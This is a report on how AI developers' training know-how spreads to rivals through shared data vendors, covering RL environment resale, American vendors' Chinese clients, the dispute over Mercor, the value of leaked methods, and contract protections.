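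Chinese developers test a vendor's data through ablation, which means training the same model with and without the data and comparing the results, according to 虎嗅网. Vendors whose data doesn't help lose the client for good. A vendor that keeps its contract can therefore conclude that its approach worked, even if the client never shares a result.

In a hypothetical case, a developer orders spreadsheet tasks from a vendor, which delivers a batch every six weeks. The first batch checks only the final total, and the developer rejects it because the model learns to guess. The second checks every cell, but the model almost never passes and learns nothing. The third checks six intermediate results, and the developer orders 5,000 more tasks. When a second developer asks for spreadsheet tasks, the vendor starts with the six checks. The second developer saves 12 weeks without seeing any of the first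 one's files. The vendor's staff may not think of the six checks as someone else's idea.

The vendor could also sell the second developer the software it wrote for checking spreadsheets, or advise that developer not to check every cell. Advice is the hardest of these to trace because it can be given in a meeting.

Developers can limit what a vendor learns by keeping part of the work in-house. Cai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes buyers that have their own environments and ask vendors only for records of reasoning that fit a specification. Those vendors still see the specification, but they don't learn how to build the environment.

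### Resale, reuse and standard products

Critics of shared suppliers often run together three kinds of sale, which differ in whose knowledge the second client gets.

| What the vendor sells | Example | Whose knowledge reaches the second client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A client's own material | A copy of its scoring guide | The first client's |
| A skill learned on the job | Spreadsheet tasks with six well-chosen checks | Partly the first client's, partly the vendor's |
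| A standard product | A working imitation of Excel, with tasks | Mostly the vendor's |

Resale of a client's material is the clearest kind of leak, but there is little public evidence of it. 虎嗅网 lists data theft and the interception of data sent through APIs among the abuses that have come to light in China's data industry. Nobody has publicly shown that an American vendor sold one developer's instructions to another.

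虎嗅网 also describes data companies that create tests for models and then sell "sprint packages" drawn from the same source. A developer that buys one can raise its score without improving its model much. The vendor is selling inside knowledge of the test, which mainly harms people who trust the results.

**Standard products** may reveal very little about earlier buyers. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes an environment that imitates Excel, which is already widely known. A model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers outsource much of this work because copying existing websites is slow, routine programming.

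**Reuse** is harder to classify because a lesson from custom work can end up in a standard product. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter article *The $500M Side Door* says vendors build their production methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use those methods to make packages for several buyers. It also describes the packages as datasets built for one developer and then resold. Such resale would be more serious, at least if the first developer had designed the dataset or paid for exclusive use.

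Vendors have a strong financial reason to sell the same thing more than once. 周一笑 reports that Mercor's gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a dataset that sells for $100,000 costs about $67,000 to produce and earns about $33,000. Selling it again would take almost no new expert work, so the second sale could earn nearly $100,000.

A developer can pay a vendor not to sell the same environment to rivals. Dagher reports that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as nonexclusive ones. If a vendor charges $100,000 for a nonexclusive environment, exclusivity would cost $400,000 to $500,000, and a vendor that expected six buyers would still earn more by selling to all of them. Exclusivity also covers only the environment, and the people who built it still know which designs failed.

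### American vendors with Chinese clients

The best-known recent evidence on shared suppliers concerns American vendors that also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes, two data-labeling entrepreneurs told Forbes that the estimate came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labeling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

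The $500 million estimate has been passed on twice, so it needs checking against other numbers. It works out to about $83 million per Chinese developer. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts each leading developer's spending at roughly $1 billion a year, so the Chinese figure is not implausibly high by comparison. But 虎嗅网 estimates China's core budget for advanced data at only 1 to 2 billion yuan, or about $140 million to $280 million. If both that and the first estimate are right, a large part of the $500 million must have been spent on simpler work.

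Reported sales by individual vendors make up only a small part of the total. Roko's Basilisk, summarizing Forbes, reports that AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers and that Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. At that rate, Mercor would get roughly $25 million to $30 million a year from them. The two vendors' sales come to about $80 million, so others would have to account for the remaining $420 million. Surge AI is big enough to account for much of that, but it doesn't disclose its customers.

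On November 11, ChinaTalk published an investigation that named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese developers. According to EconoTimes's summary, the evidence varied by company.

| Vendor | Reported link to Chinese developers | What the reports leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | Data reviewed by ChinaTalk indicated that it sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba | Whether those environments drew on another client's specifications |
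| Surge AI | SemiAnalysis believes it sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai; its chief executive met developers' executives in China | The terms of any sale and who designed the environments |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue, according to Forbes | What the customers bought |
| Turing | Named by ChinaTalk, and by the *New York Post* among vendors with Chinese business | Whether it sold environments |
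| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Named by ChinaTalk | Whether each sold environments |

The evidence is strongest for Mercor. Before ChinaTalk's investigation, Forbes had described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but did not identify what the employee bought. On September 1, Mercor published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba, and a vendor can train another company's model to advertise its own tasks. The guide also made some of Mercor's own methods public, which is different from leaking a client's methods.

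Mercor declined to comment to Forbes on its Chinese customers, while AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose customers. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but it did not establish that the reported sales included any. The findings document a market in which reuse could easily happen, but they don't show that a vendor gave a Chinese developer an American client's instructions.

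Some shared suppliers are based outside the United States, such as Appen, an Australian company that Palazzolo profiled in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. She also noted that developers can manage without data-labeling companies and have at times cut their spending on them.

Chinese developers have reasons to buy from foreign vendors. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026. He found that the local data industry's quality was relatively poor, so developers were often better off building environments in-house, and their researchers spent a lot of time on this. A standard package from an American vendor would save some of that time even if it contained nobody's secrets.

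Information can also flow from Chinese developers to American vendors. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, sales teams from the big American firms met Chinese developers who had brought lists of what they wanted. Roko's Basilisk says Tencent's request covered finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Vendors that received the request learned something about Tencent's plans, and Forbes made that information public.

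Large Chinese technology companies are more careful at home. Sixth Tone reports that they fear leaks from sensitive labeling projects and regard the data as close to a research plan. They have moved much of the work to inland regions such as Shanxi and Guizhou, where they own or tightly control the labeling centers. This approach suits simple, cheap labeling better than work that requires experienced bankers or lawyers, which may be why the same companies risk telling a foreign vendor what they want.

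### The quarrel over Mercor

The reports on Chinese sales led to a public quarrel in December 2026, in which Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, and Scale AI's founder attacked Mercor. Foody denied helping Chinese clients copy American models. He confirmed that Mercor had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Куликова, who cites Forbes.

Foody's figure and the 2 percent that Forbes reported for the second quarter could both be true, because Mercor was growing fast. It took in $614 million in the first half of the year, probably more than half of that in the second quarter, so 2 percent of the quarter's revenue would be a little over $6 million. By October, Sacra put Mercor's revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, or $750 million a quarter, and 1 percent of that is $7.5 million. Mercor's Chinese sales could therefore have grown slightly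 while falling below 1 percent of its revenue.

Neither percentage is a good measure of know-how. A few million dollars could pay for thousands of simple tasks that teach a developer nothing new, or for a handful of environments that contain the most useful lessons from Mercor's other work. Dagher cites a price of about $300,000 for a detailed imitation of the office chat program Slack, so even $6 million would buy 20.

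The critics also made claims of different strength. The weaker claim, that training data was sold to a Chinese client, can describe the sale of a standard product. The headline of Куликова's article refers to selling China "data of OpenAI and Anthropic", which suggests resale. Foody denies this stronger claim but largely concedes the weaker one. The data on sales to Alibaba that ChinaTalk reviewed supports only the weaker claim.

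All three companies have commercial interests in the argument. Micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor, and both had fallen out with it before. Scale has some standing to criticize sales to China, because it walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds while its competitors went on selling. Mercor needs to reassure its American clients but also to find some of its growth abroad. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people who knew of the plan, that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients in the region, including Chinese developers.

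Several of these vendors also work for the US government. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese article unsympathetic to the American criticism, mentions small contracts that Surge AI had with the US Army and Air Force. Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026. Some American politicians want vendors to choose between government contracts and their Chinese clients.

### When a rival buys into the supplier

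A developer that accepts a shared supplier may reconsider once a competitor owns part of it. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which was also working for several of Meta's rivals. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a senior job at Meta. Scale's files included confidential instruction manuals from Google and prompts from xAI, both competitors of Meta.

Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that rival developers feared Meta might learn about their strategy and technology. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1b revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped using Scale because of the conflict of interest, though it had reportedly begun reducing its work with Scale before Scale's deal with Meta.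 Buteau concludes that a vendor's neutrality has become part of what it sells.

There is no public evidence that Meta used its stake to see a rival's material. The other developers may have acted on suspicion alone, which would have been reasonable. Before the deal, Scale would have lost customers by favoring one developer. Afterward, Meta, as the largest shareholder, could gain from a leak even if Scale lost business.

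A company that leaves a vendor can't take back what the vendor has learned. If Google moved a project from Scale to another firm, it would have to explain the project to the new firm, and both vendors would then know about it. Scale's knowledge would go out of date over the following months, but at first the move would increase the number of people who could leak Google's methods.

A developer that switched vendors would probably still share the new one with rivals. Palazzolo and Weinberg, in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, saw Meta's deal as an enormous opportunity for Surge, which had no outside investors at the time. Surge could offer independence from any one developer because no rival owned it, but Meta was also one of its customers.

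黄小艺 and 王兆洋 report that UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million. The Chinese developer Alibaba was reportedly leading the investment, and its rival Tencent was also taking part. Because the two compete in AI, each might keep the other from getting special treatment, but a third developer considering UniPat would have to worry about both.

Foreign investment in American vendors could also leak know-how. Hovde warned in 2025 that it might give competitors access to valuable American data and intellectual property. A minority stake does not automatically give an investor access to clients' files, so a developer would need to know both who invested and what rights they received.

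### People who take knowledge with them

Contract workers move between projects quickly. Katya, the writer whose first Mercor project ended soon after she joined, received another offer a few days later. Mercor invited her to an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Workers can also sign up with several vendors, and many presumably do. Scale alone claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to 凤凰网.

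Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. Such software might stop a worker from copying instructions, but not from remembering them. If she learned on one project that a good criterion describes something a grader can check, she would naturally write her criteria that way on the next. Most people would think it unfair to forbid her to use such a general skill. It would be fairer to forbid her to reuse one client's long list of criteria for tax advice, but few people could remember such a list in detail.

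Vendors' managers can take more knowledge with them when they leave, such as why a developer rejected a batch and what it might order next. Competition for vendors' staff can therefore spread knowledge even when nobody intends to steal anything. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that Mercor tried to recruit Micro1's employees that February, ten months before the quarrel over China. One message offered confidentiality, and a Mercor representative promised to move fast and make an "extremely aggressive offer", including a cash signing bonus.

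Forbes does not say that Mercor wanted Micro1's secrets, and an experienced manager is valuable to a growing company even without them. But part of that experience is knowing what particular developers want, and a new employer gets that knowledge too.

A vendor may also trust a single manager with an important client. Forbes reports that Mercor fired the lead manager of its Anthropic account for embezzlement. Former employees said he had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Nobody has accused him of leaking Anthropic's methods. But Mercor apparently took some time to notice improper payments, which leave records, and it would have had more trouble noticing a conversation with a competitor.

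People who leave sometimes start competing firms. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, mentions an early Mercor employee who left to found a data company. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, came from a developer, Alibaba, where his work on the Qwen models included training models and producing training material. He presumably knows from that experience what a developer needs. Alibaba is reportedly UniPat's lead investor, so it seems to have more to gain from UniPat than to fear.

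**Scale AI's lawsuit.** In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had gone to work there. Scale accused him of taking more than 100 confidential documents about its customer strategies and other business, and of promoting Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers before he left. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. It said the employee had told it about old files in a personal Google Drive, but that it had never opened them and had offered to have him destroy them.

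Scale had laid off 14 percent of its staff and had just lost several leaders to Meta when it filed the suit, according to Field's *Scale AI still exists and it's suing an ex-employee over corporate espionage*. It had good reason to worry about losing customers as well as documents. No outcome of the case appears to be public, so Scale's accusations remain unproven.

Even if Scale were right, the case would be about a vendor's secrets and only indirectly about a developer's. Documents on how to serve a large customer probably describe what that customer wants, which could include its plans for training. The customer would want that information kept confidential, but it was not a party to the suit. Scale could settle with Mercor on terms that protected its own business but did little for the customer.

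### Ordinary expertise

In most industries, clients want suppliers that have worked for their competitors. A hospital hires architects who have designed other hospitals, and expects them to use what they learned. Nobody would call that a leak unless the architects copied confidential drawings. On this view, a developer that hires a data vendor is paying for its experience, and an American developer that hires Mercor benefits from what Mercor learned elsewhere.

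Much of the expertise also never belonged to an AI developer. Mercor built one set of tests with 256 professionals, including bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, averaging nearly 13 years' experience. They spent five to ten days constructing simulated companies. A banker learned in banking what makes a valuation sound, and she is as free to explain it to Alibaba's supplier as to OpenAI's. The vendor adds the ability to organize these experts. After interviewing 18 practitioners, Epoch AI concluded that the main bottleneck in making RL environments was maintaining quality while expanding, and that finding experts was comparatively easy.

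Developers who sell to Chinese companies themselves can less easily object to vendors having Chinese clients at all. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed they supply advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales are legal, although the Pentagon has blacklisted the three parent companies. Access to a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained it, so the sales don't excuse a vendor that passes on a client's methods. But they do suggest that a customer's nationality is a poor guide to whether a leak has occurred.

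The comparison with architects works less well for experimental results. A vendor can find bankers by itself, but it can't discover which scoring method improves a frontier model without one to train. In the spreadsheet example, the six checks came from the first developer's computing, researchers and failures. One way to separate this knowledge from ordinary expertise is to ask what the vendor could have offered the second developer without having worked for the first. It could still have offered the imitation of Excel and the accountants, but not the 12 weeks.

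Some clients gain more than others from a shared vendor. Suppose a vendor has learned ten useful lessons from a leading developer's orders and two different ones from a follower's. If it uses all twelve in its work for both, the leader gains two and the follower gains ten. Two equally advanced developers might both be happy to share lessons this way. A leader has more reason to insist on exclusive work or do the work in-house, but either choice means paying more and losing the follower's lessons.

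Developers seem to accept that some of their lessons will reach competitors through a shared vendor, as long as no competitor owns it. Google was ready to leave its main data vendor when a rival bought a large stake in it, but the leading American developers kept sharing Surge and Mercor, even after Mercor's breach. Some buyers, however, pay several times the normal price for exclusivity.

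## How much leaked know-how helps a rival, and for how long

Developers that pay extra for exclusive environments must think the lessons in them would help a rival. How much those lessons would help depends on what the rival already has and how soon it would have learned the same things without a leak.

### What a rival needs besides the method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The computing can be expensive even when the methods are good. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with roughly a tenth of the computing and budget of leading American models, which they rivaled on several benchmarks. DeepSeek put the computing for V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate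 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A rival with V3's recipe could have skipped many of the experiments, but it would still have needed a large cluster of chips.

The leading Chinese developers have all three resources to some extent. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that these companies still wanted people who could program Nvidia chips, and that startups were building data centers as well as renting computing power from Chinese cloud providers. Their best guess is that developers often run models on Chinese chips but rarely pretrain large models on them. The postings asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American developers. Less experienced staff might struggle to fill the gaps in a stolen recipe, although part of the difference comes from China's emphasis on hiring new graduates.

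A shortage of computing power can also limit how much a rival gains from good methods. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model in which capability is computing power multiplied by the quality of the methods, but any quality beyond the amount of computing power adds nothing. A rival with 10 units of computing power and methods worth 8 has a capability of 80. If it steals methods worth 20, it reaches only 100, while a developer with 20 units would get 400 from the same methods. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they kept buying more computing power. In that case, a rival short of chips might do better to look for different methods than to steal theirs.

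### What documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that experts don't write down, either because they can't put it into words or because they never think to. In the 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

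Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) gives some idea of what a rival would miss if it stole only a training algorithm. Before training two Qwen models on consulting, banking and legal tasks, the engineers read records of the smaller model's attempts and found that the surrounding software had caused many of its failures. A PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing these problems raised the smaller model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have added.

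The engineers also learned that ignoring attempts that ran too long, instead of penalizing them, lowered the score by 1.5 points, and that penalties for length didn't help. They favored training runs in which the model took many short steps and its tools usually worked. They admitted they had no rigorous justification for this preference, but those runs also scored best.

Mercor's lessons are public. When such lessons stay private, a shared supplier that reuses them may help a rival more than stolen files containing the same instructions, because the supplier also provides people who know how to apply them.

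### How much computing better methods save

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to six-fold a year, also from a 2024 study.

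*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which methods produced this saving. The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. A rival that combines several stolen methods should therefore expect less than the product of their separate benefits.

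The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, and at a more demanding level of performance it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of text accounted for 88 percent of that gain. All the other improvements they included came to only about 2.6-fold over 11 years.

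Both of the big changes are public, and every serious rival already uses them, so the historical rate is a poor guide to the value of a typical secret. Most secrets probably help a little, but a rare one could help as much as the transformer did. Some methods show their full benefit only at large scale, so a rival might not recognize a valuable one in a small test. Learning that a leading developer had made a method work at that scale could help the rival more than a copy of the code, and someone could pass that information on in a single sentence.

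The study's largest models had only 29 million weights, so its conclusions about larger models rest on a long extrapolation. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the methods behind reasoning models, which are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computing, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. It also can't count methods that developers have kept secret.

Newer estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar ability from different dates. It reports yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a baseline that works out to 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

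| Estimate | Basis | Yearly saving | Saving over six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated over the same years | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.6-fold (1.2 to 2.7) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of a few models | About 10-fold (2 to 400) | About 3-fold (1.4 to 20) |

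### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a leading developer spends $500 million on computing for a training run, using methods six months ahead of a rival's. If the computing requirement halves every eight months, the rival would have to spend 2^(6/8), or 1.68, times as much to get the same result:

$500 million × 1.68 ≈ $841 million

A leak of everything the leader had learned in those six months would therefore save the rival about $341 million on one run. The saving would be about $225 million at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, and between about $117 million and $873 million across Tadepalli's range.

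A single partner almost never knows everything. If the lead consisted of ten equally valuable improvements, a rival missing one of them would spend only about 5 percent more on the run, or $27 million.

A lead also affects how good a developer's models are. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to about 7 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But part of the rise came from more computing power and better data, so a leak of methods would not give a rival all 7 points.

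These rates could change if AI systems take over more AI research. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating even without more chips or human researchers, though he cautions that this figure isn't an estimate of how likely that is. With faster progress, a six-month lead would mean a larger gap in capability, and each leaked method would go out of date sooner.

### What bought training tasks show

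Public evidence on gains from partners' products mostly concerns training tasks. In the most detailed test, reported in the company's guide, Mercor's engineers trained the larger Qwen model on 1,928 tasks and tested it on 480 others. The share it completed in a single attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. None of the test's simulated companies or instructions appeared in the training tasks, and the model kept much of its gain when the engineers gave it very different software to work with. In an earlier experiment, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) nearly doubled another model's score with fewer than 1,000 training tasks.

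The trained model was still far from the frontier. A week later, Mercor (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the leading score on a revised version of the test, 68.6 percent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Mercor had changed the tasks and scoring in between.

Mercor sells such tasks and designed both the training set and the test. It did not train a comparison model on the same number of tasks from another source, so its result can't show how much of the gain depended on Mercor's tasks in particular. Mercor argues that data mattered more than algorithms, because training added 10 to 12 points while the best single algorithm choice added 3.9. But the 10 to 12 points include the benefit of the algorithm choices, so the comparison doesn't separate the two. The tasks were a standard product, and nothing in the guide suggests they contained another client's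 secrets.

The other evidence is an informed opinion from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in January 2026 that the environments it believed Surge AI had sold to Moonshot and Z.ai had "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. It reasoned that better slides and spreadsheets, which developers like to advertise, come directly from more reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but SemiAnalysis published no measurement, and both developers could have improved their models in other ways at the same time. Even if the environments caused most of the improvement, they might have contained only Surge's own expertise.

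To test how much leaked know-how helps, a developer would need three copies of the same model. It would leave the first alone, train the second on tasks from a skilled vendor that had never worked for a frontier developer, and train the third on an equal number of tasks from a vendor that had. The difference in performance between the second and third copies would be a rough estimate of the value of what the third copy's vendor had learned from its other clients. Chinese developers that already test vendors' data by training with and without it could run a similar test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

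Scores also wouldn't measure one part of the benefit, the time saved. EconoTimes, citing Forbes, reported that ready-made data may cut the time Chinese developers spend testing training approaches. One developer could finish months before another with an equally good model.

### Other ways to catch up

A leak has to offer something that a rival can't easily get by other means.

| Route | What the rival gets | Main limit |
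| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak through a partner | Part of a method, sometimes with people who can apply it | Often incomplete |
| Published papers | An explanation of a method | The developer decides what to publish and when |
| Open models | Working weights and often a description of the training | They trail the best closed models |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | Needs access to that model and doesn't reveal how to build it |
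| Independent discovery | The method and an understanding of why it works | Costs time and failed experiments |

Papers have historically been the most important route, since they made the transformer and the Chinchilla rule available to everyone. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are now a strong alternative. In the first months of 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer can improve an open model, as Mercor did, instead of starting from nothing. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert's observation that many Chinese companies took only six months to come close to the best open models. Some had started after DeepSeek.

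Business practices, such as hiring lawyers to write legal tasks, also spread openly, so nobody needs to steal them. 虎嗅网 estimates that the boom in specialized data vendors reached China about half a year after Silicon Valley.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. One is homegrown and consists of China's own computing, talent and data. The other comes from the United States and includes smuggled chips, distillation, bought RL environments, espionage and returning employees. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and developers could do something about it. If they are right, know-how from partners may explain only a small part of what Chinese developers gain from American ones. Nobody has measured the shares, and the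 routes can reinforce one another. A developer could distill a stronger model to get most of its abilities, then use a good vendor's tasks to improve on the result.

### How long a lead lasts

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Ahmed (2026) gave the latest published estimate in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warning in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

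Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict both figures. According to Business Today (2026), it concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. But a small percentage can represent months of work. Epoch AI gave a version of GPT-5.2 about 152 points on its index, and 2.7 percent of that is roughly 4 points, or three and a half months of progress. The comparison is rough because Stanford used a different measure.

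The length of the gap also depends on how it is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at irregular intervals and that two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores higher than the best American model of January but lower than the one released in May. Its lag is eight months if measured from the January model and four months if measured from the May model. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' results and compare those.

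The seven-month gap between an American model and a Chinese developer's match for it roughly limits how long a leak can help. By then, the developer has found, copied or worked around most of the methods that mattered. If a leaked method took five months to reach the developer and another month to put into use, the developer would gain only about a month. Some secrets stay valuable for longer, because a rival that matched a model through distillation may still not know how to build the next one.

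Leads in older industries were often short as well. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how fast their technology leaked to rivals. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had the details of the product or process itself within about a year. A seven-month lead in AI is short compared with that, but not extraordinary. The same lead may be worth more in AI, though, because AI methods improve so quickly.

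A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to trace the spread of ideas and found much longer delays between firms, averaging 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield asked when rivals had the information, while citations show when someone built on it in print. Part of the difference is probably the time it takes to publish, but part may be the time firms need to learn to use what they know.

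### The dispute over whether spread is harmful

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society is better off when methods spread, and they don't take a side. The company that invented a method usually loses money when it leaks, while its competitors gain and customers may get cheaper or better models. But if rivals could copy everything at once, developers would have less reason to pay for the research. Mansfield also thought his results mattered for firms' incentives to innovate.

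A company may want some of the know-how it developed to spread. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has given new environment makers exclusive contracts and, in some cases, tips on how to build environments. It thinks Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to drive prices down. If so, Anthropic has decided that cheaper environments are worth the risk that some of its advice will eventually reach a competitor.

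Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the United States can't spend billions on keeping its lead while its companies sell expertise to firms he links to the Chinese military. The Chinese government's general position, as 观察者网 reports it, is that AI should not belong only to great powers or become a cause of confrontation. Each position suits its country, since the leader has more to lose from the spread of know-how and the follower has more to gain. McCaul also assumes that the sales shorten the American lead meaningfully, which neither Mercor's test nor SemiAnalysis's opinion can establish.

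The effect of a leak on safety depends largely on the kind of method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry most about techniques for improving a finished model, because these are cheap enough for a small group to apply to a public model. A group that wanted help with a weapon might benefit greatly from a trick that was worth little to Alibaba. Methods that pay off only at enormous scale mainly help companies that can already afford to work at that scale. The spread of some methods also makes AI safer. If the inventors of RLHF had kept it secret, other developers' models might have been worse at doing what people wanted.

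tilmanr and Schaeffer raise a different safety question. They want American developers to slow down to leave more time for safety work, even without an agreement with China, and ask what would happen to the gap. A Chinese developer that depended mostly on American know-how could catch up during a slowdown, but would then have little left to copy. One that made most of its progress by itself could overtake. Stopping leaks would delay the first developer but have little effect on the second.

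## Contracts, trade-secret law and government rules

What a partner may do with a developer's know-how depends first on their contract. Frontier developers rarely publish these contracts, but such agreements usually combine a few standard terms.

| Term | What the partner agrees to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Keep the developer's information secret | People remember what they learn |
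| Ban on reuse | Use the information only for this developer | Reuse looks much like experience |
| Exclusivity | Not sell the same product to anyone else | Expensive, and may cover only the product |
| Limits on subcontracting | Ask before passing work to another firm | The developer may never hear of the other firm |
| Duties passed down | Put the same terms into every subcontract | Firms further down are harder to check and to sue |
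| Audit rights | Let the developer inspect records and systems | Other clients' files stay closed |
| Breach notice | Report a break-in within, say, 48 hours | The partner has to notice it first |

Audit rights are weakest where a developer would most want to use them, such as when it suspects a vendor of reusing its scoring guide for another client. To check, the developer would need to see that client's guide, which the vendor has also promised to keep secret. An independent auditor could compare the guides and report only whether they matched, but the auditor would then know both developers' methods.

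A breach-notice deadline normally runs from the day the partner discovers the break-in. The three inference providers that Dragos found were losing prompts had not discovered their break-ins, so even a 48-hour deadline would not have helped their customers.

### What one clause forbids

Suppose a developer's contract with its data vendor includes this invented clause:

> The Vendor shall use the Client's confidential information only to perform this Agreement. For 24 months after delivery, the Vendor shall not use the Client's grading methods, or methods derived from them, in work for any other customer. The Vendor shall bind every subcontractor to the same terms.

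In the earlier spreadsheet example, a vendor learned from a developer's rejections that checking six intermediate results worked better than checking only the total or every cell. The clause bars the vendor from giving the developer's instructions to a second client, and probably from starting that client's order with the same six checks. The vendor can still sell its imitation of Excel and employ the same accountants.

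"Probably" is necessary because the vendor's own staff thought of the six checks, and the developer only rejected the two earlier batches. The vendor could argue that the method was its own, so a better clause would settle who owns what the parties learn from rejected work.

Proving a breach would be harder than writing a better clause. Suppose the developer somehow learns that a competitor's tasks use the same six checks. Before seeing them, it thought there was a 20 percent chance that the vendor had reused its method. It expects to see the same checks 90 percent of the time if the vendor reused the method and 20 percent of the time if the vendor started afresh. The chance of reuse is now:

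(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%

That barely meets the usual standard in a US civil case, which is that the claim is more likely true than not. If good accountants would choose those six checks half the time anyway, the figure falls to 31 percent and the developer loses. Often the developer would have no evidence at all. For example, if a vendor avoids checking every cell because an earlier client's model learned nothing that way, its product contains no trace of that lesson.

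A developer that wins a breach-of-contract lawsuit might still not recover its losses. Commercial contracts often cap damages at roughly the fees paid, though a client can negotiate a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality. The contract also binds only the companies that signed it, so the developer can't use it to sue a competitor that received the method.

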